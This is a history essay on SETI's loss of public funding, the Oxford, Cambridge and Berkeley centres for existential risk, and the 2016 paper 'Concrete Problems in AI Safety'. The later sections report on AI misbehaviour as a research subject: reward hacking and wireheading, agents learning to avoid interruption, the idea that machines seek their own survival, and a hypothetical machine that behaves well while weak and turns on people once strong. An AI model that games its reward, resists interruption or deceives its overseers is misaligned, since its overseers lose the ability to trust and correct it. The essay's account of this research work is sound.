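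In the autumn of 1981 Proxmire had all SETI money removed from NASA's 1982 budget, and Billingham had to write a plan for shutting the programme down. The astronomer Carl Sagan then went to see Proxmire and convinced him that the research had scientific merit. Proxmire never opposed it again. In 1982 Sagan also published a petition in *Science* in which 70 scientists, seven of them Nobel laureates, argued that theorizing about whether aliens exist could not replace a search. The same year, astronomers recommended SETI in their official survey of priorities for the 1980s, and Congress restored the funding for 1983, at $1.65 million. Because these events came so close together, it is hard to tell how much Sagan's visit contributed, but a petition alone might not have won over the one senator who had twice stopped the money.

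### The cancellation of 1993

NASA now called the programme the Microwave Observing Project, and in 1992 renamed it the High Resolution Microwave Survey; neither name mentioned aliens. That year NASA also moved the programme from its life sciences division to the one for exploring the solar system. Billingham says Congress ordered the new name, while the historian Stephen Garber, in the same NASA volume, describes the changes as NASA's response to political pressure.

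The new names did not stop members of Congress from ridiculing the programme. By Garber's figures, its budget stayed at $1–2 million for most of the 1980s, then rose to $4.42 million in 1990 and $11.5 million in 1991 as engineers built the equipment. Congressman Silvio Conte said he did not want to spend millions on evidence of aliens anybody could find in a 75-cent tabloid. In April 1992 Congressman John Duncan called the programme a "ridiculous luxury" and persuaded the House to vote against funding it, but the Senate saved it.

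NASA's search began on 12 October 1992, 500 years after Columbus reached the Americas, and was planned to last ten years and cost about $100 million. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico listened to selected nearby stars, while a dish at Goldstone, California, swept the whole sky with less sensitivity. On 22 September 1993, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed a last-minute amendment to end the search, and the Senate agreed. Bryan hoped this would be the end of "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". He also spoke of "The Great Martian Chase", according to Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018). NASA had spent just under $78 million on SETI since the 1970s.

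Garber puts only part of the blame on ridicule. Congress was anxious about the federal deficit, and around the same time it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a multibillion-dollar physics project that had nothing to do with aliens. NASA had just fought hard to save its space station and had little influence left to defend a small programme. SETI took less than 0.1% of NASA's budget, and its engineers built much of their own equipment, so no large contractor lobbied for it. It also had no home discipline, because biologists and astronomers each considered it someone else's subject.

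Sagan's 1982 method of meeting in person failed this time because Bryan refused to meet anyone from the programme. His staff eventually offered a meeting at short notice, when nobody from NASA was available. Scientific support did not help either, although the National Academy of Sciences had backed SETI in 1982 and again in 1991, and Garber found no major scientific organisation that seriously disputed its approach. SETI lost its acceptance among policymakers in one afternoon in 1993, even though it had a fair amount of academic acceptance.

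### What private money bought

Barney Oliver, a former head of research at Hewlett-Packard who had worked on SETI since the Cyclops study, asked wealthy acquaintances in Silicon Valley for money. Donors including William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore of Intel and Paul Allen of Microsoft paid for the SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, to continue the search of nearby stars. NASA lent the equipment. The Institute called the revived search Project Phoenix. *Private Money Keeps Hunt For ETs Alive* (Sankaran, 1994) explains that the name refers to the bird that rises from its ashes. Between 1995 and 2004, the Institute's astronomers observed about 800 stars and used a second telescope to check any promising signal. They found nothing, and the survey of the whole sky never resumed.

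Larger gifts followed. Allen gave $25 million in 2001 towards an array of 350 dishes, and the Institute raised another $25 million. Together, these sums paid for 42 dishes. The array began work in 2007, but the Institute had to mothball it in 2011 when the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the state of California cut its operating funds. In July 2015 the investor Yuri Milner launched Breakthrough Listen. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Gajjar, Siemion and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a ten-year, $100 million programme. The programme bought a fifth of the observing time on the 100-metre telescope at Green Bank and about a quarter of the time at Parkes in Australia.

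Donors kept the search going, but they did not do for SETI what a government funder does for a discipline. Jason Wright, a Penn State University astronomer who searches for alien technology himself, described the consequences in *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019), a submission to astronomers' next survey of priorities. He reported that only five people in the United States had ever earned a doctorate in the physical sciences with a dissertation mainly on SETI, four of them under the same Harvard professor. Only two universities in the world taught a regular graduate course on the subject. Most people in the field were in effect "hobbyists" who wrote papers in their spare time about searches they would do if someone paid for them.

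Wright thinks this shortage reinforces itself. With few trained researchers, SETI produces few detailed proposals, and an official comparing it with better-funded subjects may take the difference as a sign of lower merit. Private money can also shift to other subjects. In June, the SETI Institute (2026) announced ten grants of its own, for subjects including planetary habitability, protein modelling and whale communication.

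### Keeping a distance from UFOs

SETI researchers have always had to explain that they do not study UFOs. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, the astronomer Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan (2017) doubt that belief in UFOs fully explains the ridicule, since politicians do not laugh at other parts of astronomy and physics because of astrology or "quantum" healing. They put much of the blame on cheap science fiction, which they say makes people who hear "alien life" think first of rubber masks and bad dialogue. This is plausible and fits Proxmire's remarks about *Star Wars*, but Wright and Oman-Reagan offer no survey of what people actually think of. SETI also could not easily disown science fiction, because Sagan wrote the novel *Contact*, about a successful search, and many space scientists chose their careers because of stories like it.

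Early false alarms had taught SETI researchers to check their findings. In 1965 Soviet astronomers announced a signal that turned out to come from a quasar, a natural object. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted nine recommendations, known as the detection protocols, for anyone who thinks they have found a signal. Under the protocols, the discoverer should share the data widely so that other scientists can test it, and everyone should look for an ordinary explanation first. Six international space societies endorsed the protocols, and almost all SETI researchers later accepted them.

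The protocols distinguish SETI astronomers from people who report flying saucers by how each group treats an odd observation. This is boundary-work, but it constrains the astronomers as well as excluding others. The protocols protect astronomers against a false announcement, but they did not address Bryan's complaint that the astronomers had announced nothing.

### From "SETI" to "technosignatures"

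After 1993, NASA avoided the subject. Wright says Bryan let it be known that any future SETI programme would put the agency's entire budget at risk. Jill Tarter, the astronomer who had been NASA's project scientist, says in Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter* that the NSF explicitly banned SETI in its call for proposals.

In 2007 Tarter coined "technosignature" for any detectable sign of technology, on the model of "biosignature", a sign of life. Her practical reason was that people inside and outside NASA used "SETI" for the whole field, for radio searches in particular and for the SETI Institute. "Technosignature" also covers laser flashes, industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere, waste heat and giant structures around stars. Unlike the programme names of the 1980s and 1990s, which had hidden what NASA was looking for, the term describes the target openly and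 links it to biosignatures, which NASA already searches for.

The new name, "technosignatures", took eleven years to have much effect. In 2018 the House of Representatives considered a bill that would have told NASA to include technosignatures, by that name, in its research. Davis (2018) reported in *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is getting a signal boost* that the proposal offered $20 million over two years. The bill did not become law, but NASA held a workshop that September to prepare for it, partly because the agency had so little expertise left. At the workshop, Michael New, a senior NASA research official, said that "technosignatures" carried less history than "SETI" and "doesn't provoke as many antibodies". By early 2019 NASA had removed most of the wording that excluded SETI and was inviting proposals on technosignatures in two of its grant programmes.

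Wright concludes that "the rebranding seems to have helped". New's remark is direct evidence that the word mattered to at least one official. But NASA acted when it expected an order from Congress. Lamar Smith, a Republican from Texas, had taken up the cause there and also helped to remove the NSF's ban. The new name had made little difference on its own since 2007, and the old one might have done nearly as well with the same political support.

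Praise from scientists had not been enough to secure NASA funding either. In 2019 NASA's inspector general mildly criticised the agency for not funding technosignature searches. NASA replied that although astronomers had praised SETI in their 2001 and 2010 surveys, no survey since 1991 had recommended that NASA fund it.

### The case for including SETI in astrobiology

Astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, became a well-funded part of NASA's work while SETI was shut out. NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy stated that "Traditional SETI is not part of astrobiology". In *SETI is Part of Astrobiology*, Wright (2018) argues that this contradicts NASA's own definition of the field, which covers the origin, evolution, distribution and future of life. Radio transmissions and industrial pollution are among the most obvious signs that Earth is inhabited today, so a definition that includes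 life's future should include technology.

He adds that technological life might be easier to find. A species that can travel between stars could spread far beyond its home planet, and an artificial signal would be harder to mistake for chemistry than a trace of gas in a distant atmosphere. Jean-Luc Margot, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), compares the two kinds of search in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026). Planned searches for biosignatures can reach only the Sun's neighbourhood, and a single large mission costs around $10 billion. A radio search covers a volume about a million times larger for far less money.

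The biologist Ernst Mayr had made the main objection in a debate with Sagan in the 1990s. He estimated that about 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and only one had developed technology. If that is typical, a search could cover a vast volume of space and find nothing. Sagan answered that nobody can know how rare such species are without looking. Both men could be right, because how much a larger search helps depends on how rare technological species are, and we can't work that out from one inhabited planet. The argument is good enough to let SETI compete for astrobiology grants, but not to determine how large a share it should win.

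Wright and Oman-Reagan also compare SETI with the search for dark matter particles. Governments fund that search generously, although nobody has detected such a particle. They conclude that SETI's problem is perception rather than merit. The comparison is imperfect, since physicists already have evidence from gravity that dark matter of some kind exists. In SETI's favour, humans are proof that nature can produce a technological species.

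### Eleven grants in thirty-one years

Funding figures in Margot's paper give a rough measure of how much the new name and arguments have helped SETI. From 1994 to 2024, NASA awarded 11 grants for technosignature research, totaling $4,189,577, or $5,573,881 after adjusting for inflation. NASA's inflation-adjusted appropriations over the same years totaled $803.925 billion, so technosignature research received about $7 of every $1 million.

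In 1992, by contrast, the programme's $12.25 million was roughly 0.08% of NASA's budget of about $15 billion, more than a hundred times the later share. That year's funding was nearly three times the total of the 11 grants made over the next 31 years, not adjusted for inflation. Milner's pledge to Breakthrough Listen was about 24 times that total, although Wright noted in 2018 that spending was running far below the pledge.

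The timing of the grants gives more reason to think the new name helped. In 2019, Wright counted only four NASA grants for actual searches since 1993, along with five from the NSF. If Margot's count uses a similar definition, NASA awarded about seven of its 11 grants in the five or so years after the workshop, going from about one every six years to more than one a year. One of them, to Wright's own group, was the agency's first outside grant to look for technosignatures other than radio signals, according to Penn State's *Wright awarded NASA grant to look for signatures of alien technology*. The grants are small, averaging about $380,000 each.

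In 2020, NASA's programme for research on planets around other stars accepted proposals to detect technosignatures. Researchers had gained entry by presenting this work as a branch of planetary science. From 2022, NASA accepted such proposals only if applicants showed that their main aim was "the advancement of exoplanet science". Margot, whose group won a grant in 2021, says this severely limits the chance of federal money because a search for signals is not mainly about planets. Margot's searches now depend mostly on private donors.

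### How much rigour can do without a discovery

Margot's own work shows that a field can test its methods carefully even when it has found nothing. His group has searched for signals from more than 70,000 stars and picked out about 100 million candidates, all of which came from human technology. To test whether its software would detect a real signal, the group added 10,000 artificial ones to the data, and the software recovered 94% of them. The group's imitation of a widely used alternative method recovered as few as 5.7% of the signals whose frequency drifted fastest.

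Such a test can set a limit on how common transmitters are even when it finds none. If astronomers examine n stars and detect no transmitter, they can be 95% confident that the fraction of stars with one is below about 3/n, with a correction for signals the software misses. For stars within 20,000 light years, Margot's limit is about one in 16,000. It applies only to transmitters that are always on, broadcast in the frequencies he searched, and have more than 2,000 times the effective power of Arecibo's former radar.

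Astronomers can respect a result like this, but it is hard to defend before a legislature. Tarter complained that SETI had to ask Congress for more money based on its previous "failures". In February 1994 even President Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, said that if anything obvious were out there, somebody would probably have detected it by then. The cancelled survey had covered only a small fraction of the sky. Good methods kept SETI respectable enough for scientists to sign petitions and donors to give, but neither those methods nor a new name could give supporters in Congress a success to point to.

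AI risk research was in much the same position around 2000, when nobody had a machine that resembled the ones Yudkowsky and Bostrom warned about. The parallel no longer holds, because researchers now have AI systems to test, while SETI astronomers still have no alien to examine. An AI researcher can give a system a task, see whether it deceives its user, change its training and try again, and a sceptic in another laboratory can repeat the experiment. The results are only indirect evidence about human extinction, since misbehaviour in a test does not show that a more capable model would escape control. But researchers can publish findings long before anyone settles the question of extinction. They need to, because conclusive proof of an AI catastrophe would come only once it had happened, whereas a radio signal would vindicate SETI without harming anyone.

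AI risk research also has something close to the constituency that SETI lacked in 1993, because companies need their AI systems to follow instructions, while none needed to detect signals from other civilizations.

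## University centres as homes for existential risk research

Existential risk research had a centre at Oxford by 2005, only three years after Bostrom published his definition of the term. By contrast, SETI astronomers found private donors after 1993, but hardly any university trained people for the work.

A university gives researchers on a disputed subject advantages that a private institute cannot easily obtain. Readers who see its name on a paper tend to assume that someone has checked the author's competence. Its staff can supervise doctoral students and apply for public research grants, and they have colleagues who know how to get a paper through peer review. An official who wants expert advice can invite a university researcher without having to defend the choice. In return, the university expects work that an existing discipline recognises, new staff whom an appointment panel will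 accept, and compliance with its rules on money, contracts and travel. These demands can be hard to meet for people who study human extinction, because no established discipline covers the subject.

### James Martin's gift and the first years at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) owed its existence to one donor. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom was already there as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. Nobody now remembers the details, though FHI staff liked to say that Oxford had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner. A small part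 of the gift funded a few researchers at FHI for three years.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and fellow transhumanist, was one of the first people Bostrom hired. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. Martin's support is therefore good evidence that one rich man took the subject seriously, but we can infer little from it about what Oxford's scholars thought.

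FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics studied the part on improving mental abilities. Enhancement was a transhumanist interest, but moral philosophers already wrote about it and public funders would pay for research on it. Sandberg says the staff produced what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about more.

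In these years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt "strongly constrained", in Sandberg's words, to write papers that were "academically legible", meaning that scholars in existing disciplines could understand and assess them. Sometimes they worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. New researchers also had to satisfy appointment panels that included faculty from outside the institute.

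Despite this constraint, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. If the four people there wrote all the journal papers, each finished one about every two months. The totals are evidence of effort but don't show how much of the work concerned humanity's future. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of it may have served the grants instead, and quotes a complaint from the time that a shortage of private money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots".

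Some of the legible work was also central to the institute's purpose. In a 2010 paper, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined how scientists put a number on a very unlikely disaster, such as a particle accelerator destroying the planet. Any such number rests on an argument that may contain a mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

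If physicists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but one argument of this kind in a thousand has a serious flaw, most of the risk comes from the chance that their argument is flawed. The exception is when the risk under a flawed argument is below one in a million. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore mostly reflects confidence in the calculation. A physicist or an insurer could check this reasoning without holding any view about superintelligence.

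In a second 2010 paper, published in the established journal *Risk Analysis*, Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described a bias in the historical record that they called the "anthropic shadow". People can only observe a past that allowed them to exist. If a type of disaster would have prevented humans from evolving, they will find no trace of it in their past, however often it strikes planets like theirs. Estimates of its frequency based on that past will be too low.

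Oxford's name could also help people with no academic standing of their own. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and that year Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Yudkowsky later wrote a paper with Bostrom, and in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) regards their co-authorship as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering academia.

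### The turn to AI and to philanthropic money

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. In January 2011 FHI held its first AI conference, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

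FHI wound down most of its work on enhancement at about the same time. Sandberg writes that academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement, but FHI expected AI and other catastrophic risks to matter more. His account suggests that FHI did not drop the topic out of embarrassment about its links to transhumanism. The institute moved from a subject that journals and funders accepted to one that many AI scientists did not accept.

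Philosophers were the easier audience. In a 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines*, Bostrom set out two ideas that people worried about AI had discussed informally for years. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a very intelligent one need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with quite different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The paper gave other philosophers a precise version of these ideas to criticise, but it did not impress people who built AI systems.

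Many of those people doubted that there was "any real science to AI safety", as Sandberg puts it. FHI's researchers responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there, partly because the technical work interested them anyway. Their work included a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on how to let people interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. Sandberg believes these papers helped make the field credible, though he is judging his own institute and other groups were doing similar work. The method was sensible because AI researchers had their own standards for what counts as a result, which philosophy papers would not have met.

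By Sandberg's figures, FHI received roughly £4 million between 2005 and 2016, of which about 60% came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed. Another 20% came from the reinsurance company Amlin, for a study of whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect disaster models might all fail together. Private donors gave the rest.

After *Superintelligence*, grants became much larger. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017. In October 2018 the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a donation of up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The donors committed £6 million of it immediately. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) lists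 the maximum as £13,428,434 over three years, with part of it conditional on successful hiring.

With the new money, staff could keep their jobs without producing work to please academic funders, and the institute grew to about 40 people. But they still depended on the Faculty of Philosophy for contracts, appointments and payments, and the faculty had not changed its idea of good research. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers that other scholars cite, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

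FHI's descriptions of itself changed in a similar way. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI said it would study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition", language familiar to transhumanists. Two years later it said only that technology might "affect the human condition in fundamental ways". By October 2008, in a version Sandberg himself calls "blander", the mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions for humanity", and the website's summary no longer mentioned technology.

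FHI's later statements were less modest. In 2011 it called itself the leading research centre on such questions, and in 2017 it said that it explored "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". Its wording had moved from understanding the future to securing it. Sandberg thinks the underlying goals were fairly constant, and he is probably right, since FHI had already mentioned humanity's long-term prospects in the first version. The bland wording of 2008 is therefore poor evidence of a change of mind, but the statements do show which parts of its purpose FHI chose to put first.

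Officials listened to FHI in these years. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, and Sandberg names eight staff members who presented to the British parliament. Ord and a colleague contributed a chapter to the 2014 report of the government's chief scientific adviser. It is hard to say how many of these invitations FHI owed to Oxford's name, because Bostrom, as a bestselling author, might have received some of them anyway.

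### Cambridge's eminent founders

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge set out to use its founders' reputations. In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalls that he had heard of the idea but had never met anybody who found it so pressing, "let alone anyone with their feet so firmly on the ground". He was about to take up a senior chair at Cambridge, where he knew Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Price introduced Rees to Tallinn, and the three founded CSER in 2012.

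In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price describes telling Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since a poor reputation might be keeping people away from serious risks. They decided that CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and its supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable. Researchers could then find out which of these subjects deserved attention.

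Price's argument depends on how much harm two kinds of mistake could do. Scientists who take a false alarm seriously waste some time and money, but laughing at a true warning of catastrophe could do enormous harm. The usual remedy, waiting for the evidence to prevail, may take too long. Price also describes a "reputation trap", in which anyone who examines a disreputable subject with an open mind becomes disreputable too. People outside the trap will not look at the evidence or listen to those inside it.

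This is a good reason to examine strange claims, but it does not help anyone decide which to believe. Price's main example was cold fusion, the supposed release of nuclear energy near room temperature, which most physicists have rejected since 1989. An eminent supporter can raise the standing of a mistaken idea as easily as that of a neglected but true one. Such support is useful only if somebody then does the research and is willing to report that a risk is negligible.

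CSER also studied risks other than AI, including engineered diseases and environmental damage, which let people join even if they doubted the risk from AI. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that AI risk seemed far-fetched compared with designer bacteria. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn, but he saw no good grounds for confidence either.

The university also used the centre as evidence of its influence. British universities submit examples of such influence to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that affects their public funding. In 2021 Cambridge's philosophers submitted a case study on CSER, *Existential Risk*. According to the case study, researchers recommended a parliamentary group for future generations in a 2018 paper, and CSER staff then set it up with members of both houses and ran its secretariat for a year. The case study also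 credits CSER with influencing a European Commission policy paper on AI.

Universities write submissions like this one to score well in an official assessment, and this one relies heavily on testimonials. An all-party group in Parliament is also an informal body that cannot make law. But the submission is good evidence that Cambridge's philosophers thought existential risk would improve their standing in the assessment, nine years after Price had worried that the subject looked flaky.

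### A computer science centre at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, on 29 August 2016. Its founder, the textbook author Stuart Russell, had given the main lecture at an FHI conference in Oxford three years earlier. Open Philanthropy (2016) provided $5,555,550 over five years, hoping that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

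Almost all of Russell's named collaborators were computer scientists at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. One was Bart Selman, co-chair of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. CHAI offered the sort of technical work that the panel had supported, so Selman could have joined without changing his mind about an intelligence explosion. CHAI's proposed topics included using text and video to learn what people value, and handling goals stated in only partly defined words, such as "health".

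Russell already had about $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many fields. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and thought he had a good reputation throughout the field. It was much less sure about the centre, giving a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years.

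Newspapers introduced CHAI in friendly and rather mild terms. *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016), in the *Los Angeles Times*, paired it with a new centre for AI and social work at another Californian university and presented both as places to study how AI could help people. Readers could easily have missed that CHAI's main funder was paying for research on catastrophic risk.

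Each centre's reception fit its founders and disciplines. Philosophy gave FHI the freedom to ask about the next million years, but its researchers had to prove themselves to computer scientists as outsiders, and their director had a long record in organised transhumanism. Rees was hard to dismiss as a crank, and CSER's range of subjects suited politicians, who could support better planning for disasters without taking a position on superintelligence. Russell did not have to persuade AI researchers that he understood AI, but his centre had a narrower set of questions, since volcanic eruptions and the ethics of future generations do not fit easily in a computer science centre.

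The comparison is limited because it covers only three centres, which differ in more than founder and discipline. CHAI opened two years after *Superintelligence*, during rapid progress in machine learning, when an AI safety centre would have seemed less odd than in 2005 whoever led it. Russell and Rees also had their reputations before they took up the subject, and those reputations were the most useful thing they brought to their centres. A university could lend a new centre its name, but it could not have given Bostrom a reputation like theirs.

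### The hiring freeze and the closure of FHI

As FHI grew, its relations with its faculty deteriorated. It came to have more staff than the faculty, according to Ough, and most of them were not philosophers. Several former staff told him that relations worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. Since part of Open Philanthropy's gift depended on hiring, the institute could not use much of the largest donation the faculty had ever received.

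Staff gradually left FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and a part-time replacement covered a fraction of her hours. The university suspended Bostrom in January 2023 while it investigated an old email of his, and let him return in August. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

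In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, 2024) itself blamed bureaucracy, citing "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation" and describes a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for an expansion of FHI's COVID-19 forecasts, but the project did not go ahead because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the money and hire outside programmers.

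Sandberg blames FHI as well as Oxford. Under the heading "Where we failed", he admits that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long. Other insiders are harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who became CSER's first executive director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system, travelled without risk assessments and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

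Some outsiders blame the institute's ideas or its director. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford, saying that the line between inquiry and activism at FHI had become blurred, and cited a paper proposing a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish policy proposals, many far more controversial. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggested, without offering evidence, that the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent backer of effective altruism, might have affected the university's attitude. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, though this was only an impression.

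The faculty imposed the freeze in 2020, before Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in late 2022 and Bostrom's email became public in January 2023, so neither scandal can have caused it. Someone Oxford had consulted about FHI's position before the email controversy wrote in the same online discussion that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then. Either scandal could still have made the final decision to close FHI easier. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute as its reason for the closure. He denied that the email had played any part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

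That reason is believable. Sandberg also mentions the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, and a small philosophy office might well struggle with 40 researchers from many disciplines, several large grants and a director who spent little time on relations with the faculty. But it does not explain why the university did not move FHI elsewhere. Staff discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or becoming fully independent. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, though no public document confirms this.

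Most of the available information about the dispute comes from FHI's side. The faculty chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research. The evidence points to a long administrative breakdown to which both sides contributed, but it doesn't show whether the faculty would have been more patient with an institute whose research it admired. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied similarly large questions in the same faculty, stayed open after FHI closed. Ough describes it as "less zany" and "more academically legible". The faculty may have been more tolerant of conventional work, but GPI may simply have been easier to administer.

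Allan Dafoe started FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, in 2017. In 2021, before FHI closed, the team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

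## Turning speculative AI risks into machine learning problems

Posts at Oxford and Berkeley gave people somewhere to study AI risk, but they did not give machine learning researchers a problem to work on. Nobody could run an experiment on Bostrom's hypothetical machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. But part of his story does not depend on superintelligence. A designer writes down a goal that differs from what the designer wants, and the machine pursues the written goal. This could happen with a robot vacuum cleaner, and researchers could study it in existing systems, where it already occurs.

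In June 2016, two months before CHAI opened, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned five faults in AI systems into machine learning problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of a real AI system. Public debate had concentrated on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. The researchers thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which they said could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

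### The five problems and the older worries

The paper is about machine learning in general, but several of the problems it describes are clearest in reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office.

Negative side effects are one of two problems that arise when the designer has written the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way if that saves time, because the vase does not affect its reward. Bostrom's solar system story describes the same problem on a much larger scale. Amodei and colleagues note that the problem already had an informal name, "low impact agents", and cite a 2012 piece by FHI's Stuart Armstrong. The obvious remedy is to deduct points for changing the environment,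 but it is hard to define what counts as a change. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its original state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still can do harm, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy.

The other is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. MIRI and others had studied an older worry, "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with the source of its own reward. Reward hacking also covers cruder tricks, some of which engineers had already seen. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

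Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when the right objective takes too long to check often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every office, so the robot has to learn from quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy. People worried about superintelligence had long asked how anyone could supervise a machine much cleverer than themselves. Paul Christiano, one of six co-authors, had written informal essays on "AI control", and this part of the paper draws heavily on one of them. In the paper, the obstacle is the supervisor's limited time rather than limited intelligence, which makes it possible to experiment. Researchers can train a program to balance a pole on a cart, show it the reward in only a tenth of its attempts, and measure how much more slowly it learns.

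The last two problems concern the learning process. Safe exploration means trying new things without doing irreversible harm. A cleaning robot, for example, should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that humanity could not learn to avoid existential disasters by trial and error. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training, where it may perform badly, often with great confidence. A robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office. The nearest older worry is from *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom describes a machine that behaves well while weak and turns on people once strong. The office robot has no such plan and only misjudges an unfamiliar place. Both problems resemble futurist worries but owe much less to them, because machine learning researchers and statisticians had already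 written extensively about both.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out the intelligence explosion, human extinction and any estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". They also set aside privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy, which they called urgent but did not treat as accidents. Under the heading "Futurist Community", they wrote that FHI and MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning, and contrasted this with their own experimental approach.

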